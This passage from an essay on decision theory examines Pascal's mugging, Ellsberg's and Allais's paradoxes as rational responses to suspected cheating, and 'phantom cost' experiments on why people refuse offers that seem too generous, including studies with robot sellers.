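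The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's post, accepted the principle of adjusting estimates but denied that a normal or log-normal prior was right for Pascal's mugging. (A log-normal prior applies the bell curve to the logarithm of the value, which makes large values less rare than under a normal prior.) Karnofsky replied that he thought such priors more reasonable in these cases than Ord did, and that most of his argument didn't depend on them. That may be true of his advice about charities, but the assessment of a promise of 3^^^3 lives depends on how much probability the prior gives to extreme values.

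A different problem arises when the number comes from a liar. Karnofsky's formula treats an estimate as a measurement with random error, as likely to be too low as too high, but a mugger's number need not measure anything. The formula would give the same result for an honest but clumsy statistician who reported the same *X* with the same error. It therefore leads Pascal to refuse without considering that the man wants his wallet, though that fact could be added separately.

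An agent could also adjust too much. If an honest adviser's figure already allows for how rare large effects are, an agent who applies the same prior to that figure counts that rarity twice.

### Ten quadrillion lives and a pint

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the large number comes from published research rather than from the mugger. The mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and hands him papers on the long-term future by Bostrom, Ord and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Pascal suspects the papers are fakes, looks them up online, and finds that they are real. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years with a billion people on it at any one time, about ten quadrillion people could live in the future.

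In a less well documented part of the story, the Mugger tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. The only people who can make a vaccine in time also run a brewery, and they are £2 short on their electricity bill. Selling one more pint would cover it, but this is the only pub that sells their beer, and the Mugger has left his wallet at home. Pascal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one in a million chance that buying the pint will stop it. Together that makes a one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion lives, which is worth ten lives.

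Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out early anyway. The Mugger agrees to divide the expected benefit by a hundred, which leaves a tenth of a life. He values this at 200 days, assuming a life lasts about 20,000 days. The correct figure is 2,000 days, so he could have asked for more than the pint Pascal buys him.

Unlike Bostrom's Pascal, this Pascal hears the number before he states his credences. Most of the suspicion about large promises doesn't apply either, because a liar and an honest man could both have found the ten quadrillion figure in a library. Pascal can still be suspicious of the plague, the brewery and the missing wallet, but a fixed discount might be enough in this case, because the research supports ten quadrillion and this Mugger can't add zeros to it. If Pascal values the pint at an hour of someone's life, then on the Mugger's original figure of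 ten lives, or about 5 million hours, Pascal should refuse once he decides the story is 5 million times less likely than he stated. His second credence may already include some of that doubt, since he gave it after he knew about the pint.

Pascal can check that the papers are real, but that won't show him how the Mugger chose them. Suppose the Mugger has a pile of papers, each of which supports either buying the pint or keeping the money, and Pascal wonders whether 90% of them support buying or only half. If a librarian picked three at random, all three would support buying 73% of the time if 90% of the pile did, and 12.5% of the time if half did. Three such papers from her would therefore favor the 90% hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of nearly 6. The Mugger would pick three that support buying in either case, so his three are no evidence of what the rest of the pile supports, even if every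 word in them is true. Pascal would learn more by asking him for the best paper on the other side.

The right correction also depends on what the Mugger chose from. If he had looked at ten charities, with a separate estimate for each, and shown Pascal the one with the highest estimate, Karnofsky's formula would need no further correction, because the other nine estimates were about other charities. If he had found ten independent estimates of the *same* charity and shown only the highest, the formula would be too generous. For a highest estimate of 2, with *s* = 1, it gives 1, while the right answer is about 0.4. A mugger could make this second kind of selection from the many published estimates of how many people could live in the future.

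Then the Mugger warns Pascal that from now on he will face such dilemmas even without a mugger. Driving to one shop might take him past an important diplomatic building, where he could collide with an envoy about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that this shop has calming blue packaging, which might stop some future leader from making a rash decision, while the other shop's packaging is a fierce orange. The Mugger congratulates him on the story but denies that the two risks must be equal, and says Pascal has to use whichever shop is even slightly safer for humanity.

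Pascal has nobody else to suspect now, but he is doing the selecting himself, so the optimizer's curse applies to him. Suppose he estimates that one shop lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion compared with the other. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, that is worth 10,000 lives. But suppose the true differences between shops are typically around 10^-18, while his guesses are typically off by 10^-12. Correcting for the curse multiplies his estimate by about 10^-12, so choosing the safer shop is worth a hundred-millionth of a life, or about 17 seconds, and he can reasonably go to the closer one instead.

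This again depends on a thin tail. If Pascal allows one chance in a thousand that the true differences are typically around 10^-14, that possibility alone is worth about 20 days of life, so he should take the longer drive.

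## How people react to offers that seem too good

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you aren't told. You will draw one ball, and you choose whether to win $100 if it is red or if it is black. You then make a second choice, between winning if the ball is red or yellow and winning if it is black or yellow.

Most people choose red over black the first time, and black or yellow over red or yellow the second. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, ambiguity, and the Savage axioms*, made this pattern famous because no single set of probabilities fits it. Someone who prefers red to black should think black has less than a 1 in 3 chance. Red or yellow wins whenever black doesn't come up, so he should think it has more than a 2 in 3 chance. But he prefers black or yellow, which has a chance of exactly 2 in 3.

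The usual diagnosis is that people dislike bets with unknown odds. They might also distrust whoever filled the urn.

### A stacked urn

*Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation* (Kadane, 1992) uses this distrust to defend expected utility theory. Kadane argues that if a decision maker gives any positive probability to the possibility that the person making the offers is acting strategically, his choices are no longer a paradox.

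Suppose you think that black and yellow are equally likely if the urn is fair, but that there is a 10% chance that someone has stacked it against whichever bet you choose. He fills the urn with yellow balls if you bet on black, and with black balls if you bet on red or yellow.

| Bet | Chance of winning if the urn is fair | Chance if it is stacked against the bet | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
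| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Black | 1/3 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.633 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.667 |

The cheat can't change the number of red balls, which is 30, or the combined number of black and yellow balls, which is 60. Betting on red is therefore better than betting on black, and betting on black or yellow is better than betting on red or yellow. These are the choices people usually make, and they maximise expected utility.

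In both choices, the two bets' chances of winning differ by a third of the chance of cheating. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of cheating is enough to break the tie, but with a $100 prize it makes red worth only about 3 cents more than black. Someone who would pay $5 to bet on red instead of black would have to put the chance of cheating at 15%. Slight distrust can therefore explain which bet people choose, but not why they would pay much for it.

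The cheat's ability to respond to the bet also matters. If the urn has no black balls, a bet on "red or yellow" is certain to win, so if both choices concern the same sealed urn, nobody can have stacked it against both. A suspicious person might still worry that the experimenter will look inside and then decide which of the two choices to play for money. The experimenter would then be in the same position as the stranger who peeks at his coin before offering a bet.

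Bordley and Hazen (1991), in *SSB and Weighted Linear Utility As Expected Utility with Suspicion*, describe a more general kind of suspicion. Their agent treats the prizes as information about the probabilities, so a $100 prize on black can make black seem less likely to him. They show that, under reasonable circumstances, he may act as though he were following one of two rival theories that replace expected utility with a different formula. Someone who saw only his choices might conclude that he had abandoned expected utility, when he was still using it but doubted the person offering the bet. Pascal also treats the prize as information when he lowers his credence in a promise because it is so large.

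Kadane also applies his explanation to a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. In a common version, people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so switching to the riskier option violates expected utility theory.

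Suppose that $5 million is worth 1.2 times as much to you as $1 million. If you trust the draw, the gamble in the first choice is worth 0.12 + 0.89 = 1.01, against 1 for the certain million, so you should gamble both times. Now suppose you think there is a 2% chance that someone has rigged the draw so that any ticket that can lose does lose. The gamble is then worth about 0.99, which is less than the certain million. In the second choice both tickets can lose, so both lose 2% of their value and the chance of $5 million is still better. This small amount of distrust is therefore enough to make you take the certain million in the first choice and gamble in the second.

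### Taking away the chance to cheat

An experimenter could separate distrust from a dislike of unknown odds by sealing the urn first and then letting each person choose whether black or yellow wins. An experimenter who can't predict the choice can't stack the urn against it. Anyone who avoided black only out of distrust should now think this bet is as good as a bet on red.

Some people might still prefer red. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* argues that people can reasonably value an increase in their chance of something good more when the chance is low than when it is high. Suppose the winning colour has either no chance or a 2 in 3 chance of being drawn, and you think these equally likely. Your average chance is 1 in 3, the same as for red. But if going from no chance to 1 in 3 is worth more to you than going from 1 in 3 to 2 in 3, you would rather have the certain 1 in 3.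 This is true even if you choose the colour yourself.

The two explanations therefore predict the same choices from Ellsberg's urn but different choices from the sealed urn. The share of people who still prefer red when nobody can cheat would show how much of the pattern is not due to suspicion. The original choices don't show that share, so they are consistent with suspicion but only weak evidence of it.

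### Two dollars to eat a cookie

Better evidence comes from experiments that vary only how generous an offer is. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten preregistered experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran.

In the first, a student walked around a university campus with a half-full container of chocolate-chip cookies. He approached people who were sitting alone, said he had some cookies left over, and offered them either a cookie or a cookie plus $2 for eating it. Then he walked off and secretly watched. When he offered only the cookie, 39.4% of people ate one, but only 20.5% did when he added $2. Many people, especially those who had refused, told him they thought something was wrong with the cookies.

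Money should have made the cookie more attractive, so it must also have made people more suspicious. Suppose a good cookie is worth $1 to you and eating a contaminated one is as bad as losing $100. You should accept a free cookie if the chance of contamination is below about 1%, and a cookie with $2 if it is below about 3%. If you would put the chance at 0.5% for a free cookie, you should refuse the cookie with $2 only if the money makes contamination seem at least about six times as likely. A likelihood ratio of that size is not unreasonable when a stranger pays people to eat something.

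The result has some weaknesses. The researchers preregistered a sample of 100, then recruited another 100 for more statistical power. Adding participants can make a chance difference look significant if the decision to continue depends on the early results. They excluded 18 of the 200 people, four of them for guessing that the offer was part of a psychology study. The article also gives two different test statistics for the main comparison, though both are significant.

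The other nine experiments used imaginary situations. In four of them, a stranger offered to pay for something that people might do for nothing. Participants rated whether they would do it on a scale from −3 to +3:

| Situation | Without payment | With unexplained payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eating an ice cream sandwich from a stranger ($100) | 0.35 | −0.79 |
| Letting a stranger into an apartment building ($100) | −0.41 | −2.16 |
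| Accepting a ride home from the airport ($100) | −0.58 | −1.69 |
| Taking a path that a woman in a park recommends ($20) | 1.56 | −0.56 |

In the ice cream experiment, 71% of the people who imagined the $100 mentioned some risk when explaining their answer, compared with 46% of the others. One of them had been happy with the free ice cream but thought $100 was so much money that there had to be something "fishy" about it.

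### Wages that are too high

A stranger who pays you to eat his food is odd no matter how much he pays. Employers normally pay people to work, so researchers can use job offers to test how people react as a normal payment grows.

Vonasch and colleagues asked 861 Americans to imagine that they were truck drivers who usually earned $20 an hour. Each saw an advertisement for a job paying $20, $30, $40, $100 or $250 an hour. Willingness to take the job rose a little as pay increased to $40, then fell at higher wages. The initial rise was not quite statistically significant. In another study, 898 people considered construction jobs that normally paid $15 an hour. Their willingness rose as pay increased to $35, then fell as it increased further to $960. On a scale from −10 to +10, their average willingness was 4.09 at the normal wage and 0.58 at $960.

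In Iran, 505 people rated on a scale of 1 to 7 how willing they were to take cleaning jobs at different wages. The usual wage for a cleaner was 5,000 toman an hour, about $1.19.

| Hourly wage (toman) | Willingness to take the job |
| --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 2.01 |
| 5,000 | 5.01 |
| 10,000 | 5.67 |
| 25,000 | 5.25 |
| 100,000 | 4.50 |

The highest of these wages was only about $24 an hour, which would hardly make a cleaner in New York suspicious. People were suspicious because the wage was so far above the normal local one. This is sensible if they are asking how often honest employers offer that much, because honest employers offer different wages in Tehran and New York.

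At 64 times the normal wage, the imaginary construction workers were still, on average, slightly more inclined to take the job than to turn it down, but they were much less keen than at $15 an hour.

These curves also don't show that suspicion grows fast enough to stop a mugger. Vonasch and colleagues assume, as Bernoulli did, that extra dollars matter less and less. Suppose that multiplying the wage by 16 makes a genuine job only four times as attractive, and cuts your credence that the job is genuine to an eighth of what it was. The offer is then half as attractive as before. But Bostrom's Pascal counts every happy day equally, so with the same cut in credence, a promise 16 times larger would be worth twice as much to him as the original.

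### The search for a hidden cost

Vonasch and colleagues call the drawbacks that people imagine *phantom costs*. These drawbacks may be real, but nobody has mentioned them. On their account, people expect the other side of a deal to look after its own interests. When someone offers far more than he needs to, people look for a reason. If they can't find a harmless one, they suppose that he is hiding his reason, which probably means that the deal is worse than it looks.

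People then weigh the drawbacks they imagine against the appeal of the money. A modest increase in pay adds more appeal than suspicion, so they become more willing to accept. Further increases add less and less appeal while the imagined drawbacks keep growing, so willingness eventually falls.

Most of the drawbacks people imagined were sinister. They thought that the ice cream might contain drugs or poison, that the visitor in the lobby wanted to rob or kill someone, and that the man at the airport might be a kidnapper. Pascal, by contrast, worries that he will hand over his wallet and the Mugger won't deliver. Someone who refuses $100 and an ice cream may well believe he would get the $100. He fears what will happen if he accepts, not just that he will get nothing, so he is more like someone who suspects the Mugger of being an evil tempter.

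Much of the evidence for this explanation comes from statistical models in which people who rate an offer as more dangerous are less willing to accept it. The same pattern could appear if people disliked an offer for another reason and then rated it as dangerous to justify refusing. Rachel McCloy, a psychologist who spoke to Scientific American for *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem ‘Too Good to Be True’*, suggested that people may also hesitate because accepting too much generosity could leave them indebted to the other person. That might explain some refusals of ice cream, but it is a less plausible reason to avoid a cheap airline.

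### Supplying a reason

If people refuse because they can't explain the generosity, an explanation should make them more willing to accept. Vonasch and colleagues tested this with an imaginary one-hour flight in Indonesia. Two airlines charged $235 and $275. The third charged either $205 or $15, and one version of the $15 offer included an explanation from a guidebook that the airline's seats were very small and uncomfortable. Participants rated how willing they were to take the third flight and how dangerous it seemed, each from −10 to +10.

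| Third flight | Willingness to take it | Perceived danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $205 | 5.26 | −2.49 |
| $15, no reason given | −1.07 | 3.52 |
| $15, uncomfortable seats | 1.44 | 0.96 |

Hearing about the bad seats made people *more* willing to fly. Uncomfortable seats are a drawback, but they explain the low price without implying that the airline is unsafe. Given what the guidebook says, a safe airline is more likely to charge $15, so by Bayes' rule the price is weaker evidence of danger. It is still some evidence of danger, and people still preferred the $205 flight.

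This supports the theory better than the models do, because the researchers changed the explanation themselves and the perceived danger changed with it. Similarly, when the woman in the park explained that she was on a game show and would win if people took her path, average willingness rose from −0.56 to 0.70, though it stayed well below the 1.56 for the version without payment.

The guidebook has no stake in selling the ticket, but the woman's explanation comes from the person whose motives are in doubt, and someone with an accomplice waiting down the path could tell the same story. Her explanation still made people noticeably more willing to go. Bostrom's Mugger seems to understand that such a story helps, since he has his own about the orphans ready.

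Young (2024) points out in *Overly good deals put us off* that a false explanation might persuade people to accept a deal they would otherwise distrust. Vonasch and colleagues suspect that shops already benefit from this when they name a sale, as with "Black Friday". The name gives shoppers an explanation for a television's low price but no information about the television itself.

A useful follow-up would repeat the flight experiment with the airline, instead of the guidebook, explaining the price. If people trusted both explanations equally, they would be letting an explanation reassure them without considering who gave it.

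### A $5,000 car

People sometimes accept offers that make them suspicious. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car worth about $30,000. The dealer had listed it at $31,500 and offered it, without explanation, for either $29,900 (about 5% off) or $5,000 (about 85% off). The seller was either a man or a robot, and either set prices independently or needed a manager's approval.

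The larger discount made people more suspicious of the car, the seller and the manager. It also made them more willing to buy. With Tim as the seller, the odds that someone would buy were 2.82 times higher at $5,000 than at $29,900, and with Salesbot they were 7.52 times higher. (Odds ratios can sound larger than they are. If 20% of people would buy at the higher price, these would raise the share to about 41% and 65%.)

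People who were more suspicious were less likely to buy, as in the earlier experiments, but the saving outweighed the suspicion. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the car is worth $30,000 if it is sound and nothing if it isn't. At $29,900, you should buy it only if you are more than 99.7% sure it is sound, whereas at $5,000 you need to be only about 17% sure. So if you were 99% sure of the car at the small discount and 50% sure at the large one, you should still refuse the first offer and accept the second.

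The possible loss is also limited. A buyer could lose $5,000 and have some trouble over a bad car, but a poisoned cookie could kill him. Lebrun and colleagues think this is the most likely reason the discount didn't put people off, and they add that buyers may expect a dealership to provide a warranty. The buyers in the study also had no real money to lose, which may have made them bolder.

The results for Salesbot suggest that people care about the motives of whoever makes an offer. Participants rated the robot as much less self-interested than Tim (2.77 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale). At the small discount they were about equally suspicious of both, but at the large discount they were more suspicious of Tim and less willing to buy from him. They also seem to have considered who chose the price. They were more suspicious of a seller who could set prices alone, and when Tim needed Steve's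 approval, they became more suspicious of Steve.

Similarly, if the man in the alley is only passing on somebody else's offer, the man's honesty should matter less to Pascal than the motives of whoever set the terms.

### A robot with a parking space

The next study used a smaller offer and got a different result. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, had people imagine looking for parking in an unfamiliar part of a city. A robot or a man points out a free space and, in half the cases, offers $10 to anyone who parks there. The 664 participants in the analysis each saw a picture of either one of five robots, ranging from a simple tabletop machine to an android copy of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, or Ishiguro himself.

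This time the money made people less likely to accept. It raised average suspicion from about 3.1 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. In the researchers' model, that extra suspicion lowered acceptance by about 28 percentage points, while the offer's other effects raised it by about 11, for a net fall of 17 points. Ten dollars is a small reward for parking somewhere that may be unsafe, whereas the car buyers stood to save $25,000.

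The researchers expected people to be more suspicious of robots that seemed more human. They found the opposite when they used participants' overall ratings of how human each figure seemed. But these ratings were higher for figures that seemed friendly and trustworthy and lower for those that seemed creepy, so a figure that people distrusted was bound to score lower. Participants also gave these ratings after hearing the offer, which may have affected how creepy the figure seemed.

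In a direct comparison of the six figures, people were most suspicious of the real man, then of his android copy. They were less suspicious of the other four robots, and their suspicion didn't differ significantly among those four. They also explained the man's behaviour by his intentions more often than they did any robot's. With the robots, they were more likely to talk about programming or a malfunction, but an offer of $10 made them more likely to talk about what the robot wanted.

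### Whether people are suspicious enough

In all these experiments, people treated generosity as information. It is harder to tell whether they drew the right conclusion, because they mostly rated their agreement with statements such as "There is probably a hidden downside to taking this job." A rating of 4 out of 7 isn't a probability, so nobody can compare it with how often such jobs really have a hidden downside.

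Even probabilities wouldn't be enough without facts about the world outside the experiment. Tom's $2 was not evidence about his cookies, since the researchers had added it to see what people would do. Those who refused gave up a snack and $2 for no good reason, but they couldn't know that, and their suspicion might serve them well with other strangers who pay people to eat things. Finding out would require knowing how often cookies that people are paid to eat are contaminated compared with free ones, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't approve an experiment to measure that.

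Vonasch and colleagues showed about 400 people an advertisement for a construction job that paid either the normal $15 an hour or $22. People who scored high on a questionnaire about distrust imagined clearly more hidden drawbacks at $22 than at $15, but people who scored low did not. This is some evidence that at least one group misjudges what the extra $7 implies about the job, unless the two groups know very different employers.

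The stakes are also far too small to settle what Pascal should do. The largest wage was 64 times the normal one, while the Mugger's final promise is 10^18 times what he asks for. Suppose one person's credence in a promise of *N* times the normal amount is 1/(2*N*), and another's is the same plus one in a million. At *N* = 64, both have a credence of about 0.78%, and no questionnaire could detect the difference. Now suppose the Mugger promises each of them 10^18 Utils for a wallet worth 1 Util. The first person values the promise at half a Util and should refuse, while the second values it at about a trillion Utils and should pay.
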